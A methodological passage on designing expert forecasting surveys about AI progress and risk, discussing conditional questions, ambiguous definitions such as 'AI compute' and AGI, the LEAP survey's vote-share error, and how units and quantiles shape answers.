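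A separate team turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 questions, so the interviewees did not have to write precise questions themselves. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the extinction risk below 1 percent, spent about a minute on each question. Five people familiar with the views of concerned experts ranked the questions on those experts' behalf. The resulting shortlist had 13 questions, including two popular ones from the forecasting site Metaculus. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these, while 11 concerned experts each answered three or six chosen at random. In a later survey, the superforecasters rated two more questions from the interviews and eight more from forecasting sites.

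The table gives the average share of uncertainty that some of the questions removed. A dash means the experts did not rate the question.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.3% | – |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel or other basic services (by 2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
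| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years (to 2030) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power (by 2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap (by 2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Compute spending is high, AI is hard to align and politicians pay little attention (by 2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned (by 2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

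Both the experts and the superforecasters learned something from questions about concrete harm. The experts also valued questions about alignment, meaning whether AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, but the superforecasters mostly did not. The one question only about an economic driver, deep-learning revenue, was fairly informative for the superforecasters and less so for the experts. The experts learned much more from the question that combined high compute spending with difficult alignment and little political attention, but they did not rate a question on compute spending alone, so the study doesn't show how much spending contributed.

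Of the 13 interview-based questions that the superforecasters rated, nine were more informative than all ten popular questions from forecasting sites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the sites choose questions for general interest, not for what they reveal about extinction, but it still shows that popularity is a poor guide for an organiser who wants to learn about a distant effect. Questions on whether AI would make films or play chess well removed practically none of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

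The ranking of individual questions is much less secure, because with so few respondents none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. One superforecaster gave the event in which AI shuts people out of basic services a 0.5 percent chance, but would raise their extinction estimate from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Half of that person's total extinction risk therefore came from cases where this event happens, and the question reduced their uncertainty by 25 percent. The other seven averaged a reduction of only about 0.5 percent.

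Organisers may also have to wait decades for answers to the most informative questions. Questions with dates from 2040 to 2070 removed an average of 5.9 percent of the experts' uncertainty, compared with 0.6 percent for questions about 2030.

### How conditional answers can mislead

Experts may treat a condition as evidence rather than as a cause. If the largest training run reaches 10³⁰ FLOP, the ministry's expert can infer not only how many chips a company owns, but also that earlier models probably made money, because investors would otherwise have been unlikely to pay for it.

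Suppose the expert gives AI a 40 percent chance of becoming highly profitable by 2030, and gives the large training run an 85 percent chance of happening if AI is profitable and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. Suppose they also believe that a growth speed-up depends only on profitability, with a probability of 23 percent if AI is profitable and 3 percent if it isn't. These beliefs lead to exactly the answers in the earlier example: a 40 percent chance of the large run, a 20 percent chance of a speed-up with it and a 5 percent chance without it. A ministry that read those answers as cause and effect might pay for a giant training run to raise the probability of a speed-up from 11 to 20 percent, but according to the expert's own beliefs, the probability would stay at 11 percent.

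McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal. This is reasonable for a warning system, which can use signs that predict an outcome without causing it. A ministry choosing between policies needs to ask about causes, for example how likely a speed-up would be if the government paid for the run regardless of whether AI was profitable.

Experts can also draw different inferences from the same condition. When asked to assume that no AI system would be both capable and aligned by 2070, the concerned experts raised their estimate of extinction risk by half on average, while the superforecasters lowered theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the condition as a sign that nobody had built such a capable system. Asking separately whether a capable system exists and whether it is aligned would have removed the ambiguity.

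Correlated drivers cause another problem, because separate conditional questions can't show how much the drivers' effects on a forecast overlap. Suppose high compute and high investment would each raise the expert's forecast from 11 to 20 percent. If the two nearly always occur together, learning that both have happened should leave the forecast at about 20 percent, because the second fact adds little to the first.

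To deal with the overlap, the researchers asked the superforecasters about every combination of four events: pathogens, exclusion from services, power-seeking and mass deaths. Seven responded, and their group estimate of extinction risk if all four events happened was 10.7 times its original level. In the earlier surveys, the four events had raised individual estimates by average factors of 1.9, 13.4, 2.4 and 23.2. Multiplying these gives a factor of about 1,400, which would raise the group's original estimate of 0.25 percent far above 100 percent. Overlap explains only part of the difference, because the earlier factors are averages of individual ratios, which a few extreme answers can dominate, whereas 10.7 comes from the group's average probabilities.

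Asking about combinations quickly becomes a burden. Four yes-or-no events produce 16 scenarios, and experts must estimate how likely each scenario is and how likely the outcome would be under it. Four drivers with three levels each would produce 81 scenarios. Even without combinations, 13 questions at 20 minutes each take more than four hours. The experts were willing to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions.

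The individual answers are also hard to get right. Forecasters often began with probabilities that contradicted each other, such as a 30 percent chance of an event, a 10 percent extinction risk if it happened and an overall extinction risk of only 2 percent. The first two numbers imply an overall risk of at least 3 percent. The survey software flagged such errors and prompted forecasters to revise them, which makes the answers consistent but not necessarily accurate. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask conditional questions or on whether people answer them accurately. For most projects, they recommend writing only one or two questions per interview.

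### From scenarios to measurable indicators

Foretell, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, required less of its forecasters. They predicted the values of ordinary statistics over the next year or so, and CSET worked out what the forecasts implied for larger questions. In October 2020 the platform had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students in relevant fields.

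*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains that the project began with scenarios for 2025. CSET considered whether tensions between the United States and China would rise or fall and whether the AI industry would boom or decline. It dropped the combination of lower tensions and a declining industry as unlikely, which left three scenarios. CSET then listed predictors for each scenario (trends that would come before it) and chose one or more metrics for each predictor.

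One chain starts from the scenario in which tensions rise and the AI industry booms. Rising US–China tensions are a predictor of this scenario, and trade between the two countries is one metric of tensions. The forecasters expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion less than a statistical projection from past data. CSET calls this gap the trend departure. To compare metrics with different units, it divided the gap by the projection's 95 percent confidence interval of $156 billion, which gave 0.9.

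The other metrics for tensions were US visas for Chinese nationals with exceptional abilities (1.1), unfavourable public opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace (0). The simple average of all four was 0.6. When CSET gave trade a weight of 50% and the incursions 10%, the average rose to 0.8.

Rising tensions also predicted the scenario in which the AI industry declines, so this chain could not distinguish between the two scenarios, but commercial investment in AI research could. Its metrics were the revenue of large technology companies (0.3), private fundraising by technology companies (0.3) and job advertisements in machine learning (0). Their average of 0.2 slightly favoured a boom. CSET concluded that the two scenarios were close in likelihood and that the scenario with falling tensions had become less likely.

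This design can show that something is changing faster than past data would suggest, but it gives little information about how likely each scenario is. CSET assumed that falling trade indicates tension instead of asking the forecasters whether it does, and how strongly. It recorded only whether each predictor pointed towards or away from a scenario. It chose not to calculate an overall score for each scenario because, with so few metrics, the choice of predictors and weights would have magnified the errors.

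The links between metrics and scenarios can also fail. In 2020 the pandemic disrupted travel regardless of US–China relations, so a fall in visas that year was weak evidence of political tension. An organiser could partly solve this problem by asking experts how likely each metric value would be under each scenario. If strong private fundraising is twice as likely in a boom as in a decline, observing it moves even odds to two to one in favour of a boom. Also observing strong technology revenue, with the same ratio, would raise the odds to four to one, but only if the two metrics were independent within each scenario. If the same stock-market rally drove both, the odds would stay near two to one.

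CSET later tried the approach on the future of the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley. It broke the question into measurable components and used the crowd's forecasts to judge between experts who disagreed. Forecasts can help resolve disagreements about how a metric will change, such as whether the Pentagon will sign more contracts with technology companies, but not about whether the number of contracts reflects the relationship.

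### Counterfactual questions about past inputs

In answering a counterfactual question, experts estimate what would have happened if a driver had been different in the past. This avoids confusing evidence with causes, because they estimate the effects of changing the driver itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that included such a question. The survey was conducted in October 2023 among researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Of those contacted, 15 percent (2,778 people) took part, though most questions went to only some of them.

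The survey covered five inputs: researcher effort, the falling cost of computation, work on larger and more widely available training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been if only half as much of each input had been available over the past decade. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computation would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. They considered all five inputs important, and their answers were spread fairly evenly across them. Grace and colleagues see this as evidence against the common view that cheap computation is the dominant driver.

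The ranking may partly reflect the wording, because "half" meant different things for different inputs. For computation, respondents imagined that costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If costs actually fell 100-fold, this would mean a 10-fold fall, leaving computation ten times as expensive at the end of the decade as it actually was. Halving researcher effort is a much smaller change, so its effect would naturally seem smaller.

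Even for a single input, "half as much" can mean very different things. At the growth rates in the previous section, effective compute grows by 1.1 OOM a year, or 11 OOM in a decade, of which spending contributes 5.4. If developers had spent half as much every year, effective compute would have ended the decade 0.3 OOM lower, or about 3 percent less growth. If spending had instead grown by half as many OOM each year, effective compute would have ended 2.7 OOM lower, or about 25 percent less growth.

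Respondents may well have interpreted the question in different ways. Their estimates for each input varied widely, and many more than expected said progress would have slowed by 0 or 100 percent. Grace and colleagues suspect some people misunderstood the question.

The inputs also overlap. Funding pays for researchers and compute, and researchers produce better algorithms. A respondent asked to imagine half the funding has to decide whether the other inputs shrink too. If they do, part of the same loss will be counted under several inputs. An organiser should therefore state the size of each change as a factor and specify what else stays the same. Asking about two inputs changing together would also help, since a shortage of data may matter more when compute is plentiful. The answers will still be hard to verify, because nobody can rerun the decade with less funding.

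### From a test score to a risk

The designs so far start from an event or an input, but an organiser can also start from a measured level of performance and ask what it implies. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, show what an AI model can do under test conditions, but they don't show how much harm people could cause with it. In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues tried to link the two for cyber risk by asking experts to estimate probabilities using information from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises.

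The experts saw the tasks in ascending order of difficulty, and participants reported that this had biased their estimates upwards. For example, suppose an expert gives an attack a 10 percent chance of success without AI. They then consider ten models, each able to solve a harder exercise than the last, and add three percentage points each time because they expect a more capable model to be more dangerous. They reach 40 percent by the tenth model, but might have said 25 percent if they had seen only the hardest exercise.

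The participants' reports show that the order may matter, but not by how much. To measure the effect, an organiser could randomly give half the panel the exercises in descending order and compare the two groups' medians for the same exercise. Alternatively, showing each expert only one level of difficulty would remove the pressure to raise each answer above the last, but it would require a larger panel, and differences between the experts at each level may be mistaken for differences in risk.

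When a question is conditional on a test score, experts may also treat the score as evidence of other abilities. For example, a model that solves a difficult hacking exercise is probably good at programming and planning too. This inference is reasonable as long as the abilities improve together. If a developer trains a model specifically on hacking exercises, its score could rise without the other improvements, and the experts' estimates would then overstate the risk. The organiser can guard against this by asking the experts which other abilities they are assuming and testing the model for those as well.

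## How vague definitions lower agreement

Experts can interpret the name of a driver in different ways, just as they can a test score. "AI compute" could mean the operations in the largest training run, the capacity of every AI chip in the world, or the part of that capacity that serves customers. If the organiser doesn't specify a meaning, each expert will choose their own, usually without saying so. Their answers will then differ even where they expect the same future.

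### Two sources of spread

Suppose the planner asks a panel by what factor AI compute will grow over the next 40 months. Half the experts think of the largest training run, which would grow about 210-fold at its present rate of 5× a year. The other half think of the total installed capacity of AI chips, which would grow about 21-fold if it grew at 2.5× a year, the recent growth rate of additions to it. The two groups' central answers would differ by a factor of about 10, although all the experts may agree about both quantities.

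Within each half the experts do disagree a little. Their answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, so about two-thirds of them lie within a factor of two of the half's central answer. The variance of the whole panel's answers then has two parts:

*total variance = average variance within each reading + variance between the readings' averages*

The variance within each reading is 0.3², or 0.09. The average of each half lies 0.5 OOM from the average of the whole panel, so the variance between readings is 0.5², or 0.25. The total variance is 0.34, nearly three-quarters of which comes from the wording. This gives a standard deviation of 0.58 OOM, so a planner who sees only the pooled answers would think the experts typically differ from the central estimate by a factor of almost four, when the factor is two among experts who understood the question in the same way.

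The median is also misleading. It falls between the two halves of the panel, at about 67-fold, which is three times too low for the largest run and three times too high for installed capacity. Hardly any expert expects that much growth in the quantity they had in mind. Recruiting more experts would not help, because a panel of a thousand split the same way between the two readings would have the same median.

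It doesn't take half the panel to cause trouble. If a share *p* of the experts adopt a second reading, and the two readings are *d* apart, the formula becomes:

*total variance = σ² + p(1 − p)d²*

If one expert in ten thinks of installed capacity instead of the largest run, the variance doubles from 0.09 to 0.18, while the median falls by only about 9 percent. Reporting the median therefore protects the central estimate against a few misreadings, but they can still make a panel that largely agrees look divided.

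Published measures of disagreement rarely separate different readings of a question from different beliefs about the future. The largest current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes 49 percent of the variation in LEAP forecasts to individual experts' uncertainty and 51 percent to disagreement between experts. Differences in interpretation could contribute to either share. When a question has two readings, an expert who settles on one without noticing the other adds to the apparent disagreement. If the expert notices both and gives a range wide enough to cover them, this adds to the apparent uncertainty about the future.

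An organiser can roughly gauge the problem by also asking the experts for the driver's present value. Someone who answers 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is thinking of the largest training run, and someone who answers in millions of chips, of the installed stock. The organiser can then group the forecasts by interpretation and calculate both parts of the variance. For a more thorough check, the organiser could give a random half of the panel the vague wording and the other half a precise one. In the example, the precise wording would reduce the variance from 0.34 to 0.09.

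### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to check for vague wording. They imagine a clairvoyant who can look up every measurement and document that will ever exist but won't make any judgements for the asker. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. The question "How much will AI compute grow?" fails this test.

"How much compute will frontier models need in 2030?" also fails the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant would have to ask which models are at the frontier, whether later stages of training count and what to do about abandoned runs. A version that passes might read: *What is the highest training compute, in FLOP, that Epoch AI's database lists on 30 June 2031 for a model announced in 2030? Count every stage of the model's training, including that of any earlier model it was built on, but not abandoned runs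 or experiments. If the database gives a range, use its central estimate.* The six-month delay gives the database's editors time to estimate the compute of models announced in December.

For data, the vague question might be "How much data will AI models be trained on?" A developer who trains a model on 20 trillion tokens and goes through them four times has used either 20 or 80 trillion tokens, a gap of 0.6 OOM. Text written by other models and tokens that represent images would widen it. The planner could ask instead: *What is the largest number of text tokens in the training set of any language model announced in 2030, according to documents its developer has published by 30 June 2031? Count a passage once however often the training repeats it. Include text written by other models, and leave out images, audio and video.*

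Both questions also need a rule for what happens if the source disappears. A common solution is to have a few specialists from outside the panel estimate the answer. This reintroduces some judgement, but only as a last resort.

Deployment is harder to define, because "How widely will people use AI at work?" could refer to how many people have tried it once, how many use it every week, or how many hours they spend using it. LEAP asked what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030, according to a future edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study. If the study gave a range, the midpoint would count. If there was no new edition, the institute running LEAP would choose a similar study or, if there was none, ask the panel for an estimate.

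Even this question gave panellists a misleading baseline. Its background text cited the study's estimate that generative AI assisted 1.3 to 5.4 percent of work hours, then gave a baseline of 2.0 percent and described it as the average of that range, which is actually 3.35. The 2.0 percent came from an earlier version of the study. A later version gives 1.6 to 6.6 percent, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint of 4.1. A panellist who expected AI-assisted hours to quadruple would forecast 8, 13 or 16 percent, depending on which of these three figures they started from. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18 percent, which is nine times the baseline in the question but little more than four times the revised one.

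Some concepts fail the clairvoyant test even when they are defined at length. LEAP asked what share of sales of recently approved drugs would come from "AI-discovered" ones. A drug qualified if its development made significant use of AI in processes that probably would not have occurred without AI capabilities from after 2022. A clairvoyant could see what a company did, but not what it would have done without those capabilities. A majority of five specialists would decide doubtful cases, so forecasters also had to predict the specialists' standards. For 2040, the top quarter of experts expected such drugs to earn at least half the sales, and the bottom quarter expected less than a tenth. Some of that gap must be real disagreement about drug development, but the experts could also have interpreted the definition in quite different ways.

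An easy way to find such faults before the survey is to have two colleagues separately look up the answer for a past year, such as 2024. If they find different numbers, the wording isn't ready.

### Every task and every occupation

Definitions had a large effect on the AI forecasts in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. One question was about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about the full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

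An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task (high-level machine intelligence) can presumably do every occupation (full automation). Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Respondents to three surveys instead predicted that it would come later, as shown by the following forecast years for a 50 percent chance of each.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
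|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap is too persistent to be an accident of one sample. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. The answer format doesn't explain the gap either, because both results combine respondents who gave dates with respondents who gave probabilities.

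Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause but point to two differences besides the definitions. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured the hardest case will probably take "all occupations" more literally than somebody who reads "every task" without examples.

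Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption, as professional readers of the survey have done. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question expressly excluded deployment. A respondent who made the same assumption would have added the time that companies and regulators need to let machines take over, and would have given a later date.

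An experiment with four groups could separate these explanations. Each person would be randomly assigned either the task or the occupation definition, with or without the preceding examples. If the examples caused most of the gap, people would give similar dates for the two definitions when both had the examples or both lacked them. Without this experiment, the 69-year gap reflects everything that differed between the two questions, so it cannot be used as a correction. The gap shrank by 35 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although their questions were very similar.

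Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no standard definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes that AGI should match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much higher bar. It requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. High-level machine intelligence is more demanding still, because it includes physical work. A panel asked only when "AGI" will arrive could contain supporters of all three definitions, and the XPT's forecasts depended heavily on which definition the question used.

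A good definition can also be misreported. A footnote in the institute's own article on the 2026 results describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, not the 90th percentile. The headline date is also easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming they do, a median year of 2050. For an expert who gave both answers, the overall chance by 2050 is 40 percent. It does not reach 50 percent until around 2057, if one interpolates between the median experts' answers for 2050 and 2065.

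### A share of votes or a probability

Panellists and organisers both seem to have lost track of what the numbers meant in one question from LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025. The question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI would be a capable assistant that rarely solved difficult problems. With moderate progress, it would be an effective collaborator that could handle almost any freelance software job of up to five days. With rapid progress, it would match or surpass the best human minds and workers. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030.

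The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these figures as the chance of each scenario. In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the panellists had predicted a share of votes. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 70 or 90 percent, but it is not 55 percent.

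The pseudonymous blogger titotal then worked through the possible readings in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. According to titotal, the report's main text described the result as the probability of rapid progress, while a footnote described it as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid", but the survey had asked for neither. The table uses titotal's assumptions about the future panel and follows one expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance.

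| Reading of the question | Assumption about the panel | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | None | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to get the most votes? | 90% likely if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 36% |
| What share will vote for "rapid"? | 49 of 57 panellists if progress is rapid, 13 of 57 if not | 37% |

The last figure is the average of the two possible shares, weighted by their probabilities. It is the best answer if the organisers penalise the square of the error, as titotal reports they do. If they penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be the more likely of the two shares, which is 13 out of 57, or 23 percent. titotal's own figures for these two cases are slightly lower, at 35 and 20 percent. Few panellists will have worked this out during a long survey.

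The published average is a poor guide to how likely experts think rapid progress is. The same answer can imply different probabilities, depending on how an expert expects the panel to vote. Suppose an expert understood the question correctly and answered 23 percent. If the expert held titotal's view of the panel, in which 23 percent would vote for "rapid" even if progress were *not* rapid, the answer would imply that the expert thought rapid progress almost impossible. If the expert instead expected 90 percent of panellists to judge correctly in either case, it would imply a 16 percent chance. It would imply a 23 percent chance only if the expert expected the panel to be unanimous and right.

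The institute asked experts to predict how a panel would vote because nobody can settle objectively whether progress was "rapid", whereas the organisers can count the votes in 2030 and reward accurate predictions. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that even an expert who would call any outcome rapid can usefully forecast what their peers will say. titotal accepted the case for questions that can be scored but replied that one number cannot separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. An expert who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and trusts the panel to judge it correctly will give the same answer as one who thinks the panel will vote at random between "rapid" and "not rapid".

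By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't show how the panellists understood that question. At least one of them, a superforecaster, said publicly that he had misread it. The damage is limited, since this was one of 18 questions and Karger maintained that the report's main findings had other support. But the question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and readers were likely to quote the result.

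titotal's remedy was to ask for the probability of each scenario directly and add questions that can be scored, such as which scenario will get the most votes, or what share of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. The institute's 2026 question on AGI goes part of the way. It asks for the probability that more than half the panellists will agree that AGI exists, so the answer is at least a probability. It still combines the expert's view of AI with a view of the panel.

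Bouchard also criticised the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and panellists had no option for less progress. Bouchard suspected that setting the minimum so high would raise the answers. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied that the slow scenario was also the best match for anything slower. He added that some panellists thought the world had already reached it. A vote for "slow" could therefore come from someone who expects AI to stagnate or from someone who expects several more years of useful improvement, depending on what they think AI can do today. Nobody has compared the question with a version that starts from no progress, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the high minimum raised the answers.

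Murphy and colleagues excluded another LEAP question from their analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation". It asked what percentage of weekly teaching hours American schoolchildren would spend using AI tools, but the background text mostly gave the percentage of *students* who had used AI, such as the 49 percent who used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least weekly. Panelists could easily have confused the two. If half of all students used AI for one of their 28 weekly hours, the right answer would be 1.8 percent, but anyone thinking of the share of students would answer 50 percent.

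### Sackman's objection to Delphi questions

Complaints about vague questions are almost as old as the Delphi method. Sackman made one in 1974 as part of his case against the method. He held Delphi studies to the standards of psychological testing, which require evidence that a questionnaire's items measure what they are supposed to measure. He objected that Delphi organisers asked about loosely described future events and then presented the answers with more precision than the questions could support.

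Replying to Sackman in 1975, Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that Sackman had blamed the method for its users' faults. Joseph Coates, who also replied that year, thought Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was meant to gather considered judgement where firm knowledge was unavailable, not to measure anything.

Goldschmidt's defence of Delphi is convincing on vague wording. Delphi doesn't require loose questions, and experts can comment on the wording in the first round so that the organiser can revise it before the second. Coates's defence is less useful to the planner. A discussion can be valuable without an exact question, but a planner who has to reserve a certain number of gigawatts is treating the panel's median as a measurement, so Sackman's standard applies.

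His objection also affects how to interpret the narrowing of answers between rounds. Suppose the planner's panel sees the first-round comments, and the experts who were thinking of installed capacity realise that the others meant the largest training run. They switch, and the standard deviation falls from 0.58 to 0.3 OOM without anyone changing their mind about the future. This is a real improvement, but it comes from a shared definition rather than better forecasting. If the experts see only the median, the result could be worse. Both halves of the panel might move towards 67-fold growth while still forecasting different quantities, and the consensus figure would describe neither quantity.

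### What a precise definition cannot do

A more precise question sometimes reduces agreement. Suppose one expert expects the largest training run to grow 200-fold and installed capacity 20-fold, while another expects 20-fold and 2-fold growth. If they are asked about "AI compute", and the first thinks of capacity while the second thinks of the largest run, both will answer 20-fold and appear to agree, although their forecasts differ by a factor of ten on each quantity. Precise wording would reveal this difference. The planner should welcome that, but an organiser who judges questions by how much consensus they produce would return to the vague version.

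A precise question can also direct the panel to the wrong quantity. LEAP's question on investment, for example, uses an exact series, global private investment in AI as reported by Our World in Data. The series stood at about $130 billion in 2024, and the median expert expected $260 billion in 2030. But the series leaves out publicly traded companies, internal research budgets and the construction of data centres. Epoch AI's figure for all capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. The experts could predict the series perfectly and still tell the planner very little about the money that pays for large training runs.

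A similar problem arises when a question depends on a figure that companies can choose not to publish. The median forecast for the best 2025 score on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, was 20 percentage points too low. Based on the few dozen explanations that respondents gave, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that many of them overestimated companies' reluctance to report high scores on a cybersecurity test, so they were partly forecasting what companies would publish. The compute question above has the same weakness because it counts only announced models. An organiser who cannot avoid this can ask a second question about the gap between published and actual figures, for example how much larger the biggest unannounced run is likely to be.

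Longer definitions also have a drawback. LEAP's scenario question was three and a half pages long, and titotal noted that it ended without a reminder of what respondents were being asked. Repeating the question next to the answer box would have added one line.

Finally, experts who share a definition and the same data can still disagree. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The panellists saw a current figure of 1.5 hours for tasks that the best model completed 80 percent of the time. Their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were close: 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public. But their median forecasts for when the figure would reach eight hours were 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively. Since all three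 groups had the same benchmark and starting point, the nine-year range probably reflects different beliefs about the pace of progress. It corresponds to the 0.3 OOM of disagreement that remains in the planner's example after everyone has understood the question.

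## Units, dates and probabilities in the answer

Even when experts share a definition, the form of the answer affects what they appear to believe. The public's answers to LEAP's two questions on the METR benchmark, for example, are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 implies that the spring figure of 1.5 hours would double in about eight months. At that pace the figure would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, yet the public's median date for that was 2037. Respondents may have expected a sharp slowdown, or found it harder to extrapolate to a date than to a number of hours. An organiser who had asked only one of the questions would not have noticed the discrepancy.

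### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

The planner could ask for the compute of the largest run in 2030 (a level), the factor by which it will grow each year, or the time it will take to double. With a starting level *L₀*, a yearly growth factor *g* and a period of *T* years, a calculator converts one into another:

*level = L₀ × gᵀ*

*doubling time in years = log 2 ÷ log g*

At the present 5× a year, compute doubles about every five months.

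People are bad at doing this conversion in their heads. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed participants exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue each one by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value. The underestimates were larger for faster growth, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

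The error could be enormous for compute. Suppose the largest run grew from 1 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Someone who expects it to grow by the same *amount* every year will forecast 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP five years later, while someone who expects it to multiply by the same *factor* will forecast 1.6 × 10³⁰, over 600 times as much.

The choice of unit can reduce how much people underestimate exponential growth. In *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (2020), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele asked people how many infections a set of public-health measures would prevent. Most participants drastically underestimated the number. They did better when the researchers described the epidemic by its doubling time instead of its growth rate. When asked how much time the measures would gain, the median participant answered correctly.

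AI experts usually plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, so they are probably less prone to this bias than the participants in these experiments. The XPT's low spending forecasts don't show whether its forecasters had the bias, because someone who underestimates compounding and someone who expects spending to level off will both give a low figure for 2050.

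Experts who are asked for a growth rate don't have to work out the compounding, but the rate is only meaningful with a starting level and two dates. The *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* from JLL, a property services company, forecasts that the world's data-centre sector will grow 14 percent a year for five years. Tarre (2026), in *AI supercharge drives USD $3 trillion data centre boom*, gives JLL's capacity figures as 103 GW in 2024 and 200 GW in 2030. Growth of 14 percent in all six years would give 226 GW, so the figures match only if the growth covers five of them.

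Units also affect averages. Suppose one expert expects the largest run to grow 3× a year and another expects 7×. The average of their growth factors is 5×, which gives about 3,100-fold growth in five years. Their doubling times are 7.6 and 4.3 months, and the average of these gives about 1,100-fold growth. If they had instead forecast the size of the largest run in five years, the average would be about 8,500-fold growth. The experts hold the same beliefs in all three cases. Medians mostly avoid this problem, because converting the units either preserves or reverses the experts' order, so the middle expert stays in the middle.

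For compute, it is probably best to ask for a level in powers of ten and have the software display the growth rate each answer implies. An expert who enters 30 (meaning 10^30) for the end of 2030 would see that this implies growth of 4× a year since Grok 4, and could change the answer if that looked wrong.

### Points, ranges and quantiles

A request for a single best estimate is ambiguous. Suppose an expert's uncertainty about the largest training run follows a bell curve on the scale of powers of ten, centred on 10³⁰ FLOP with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The expert's median is 10³⁰ FLOP. The mean is 1.9 × 10³⁰, because a few very high outcomes raise it, and the single most likely value is 2.7 × 10²⁹. The expert could honestly report any of these, and the highest is about seven times the lowest.

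Quantile forecasts remove ambiguity about the probability attached to each number. LEAP usually asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 18 percent and a median 25th percentile of 9 percent. The typical expert was therefore 75 percent confident that the share would be at least 9 percent.

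The choice of quantiles to ask for depends on the decision. A planner who accepts a 10 percent risk of having too little electricity needs the 90th percentile, which LEAP's format does not include. The planner could estimate it by assuming a bell curve, on which the 90th percentile is 1.9 times as far from the median as the 75th. But if the expert sees a small chance of an investment boom far outside the usual range, the expert's 90th percentile could be much higher than this estimate.

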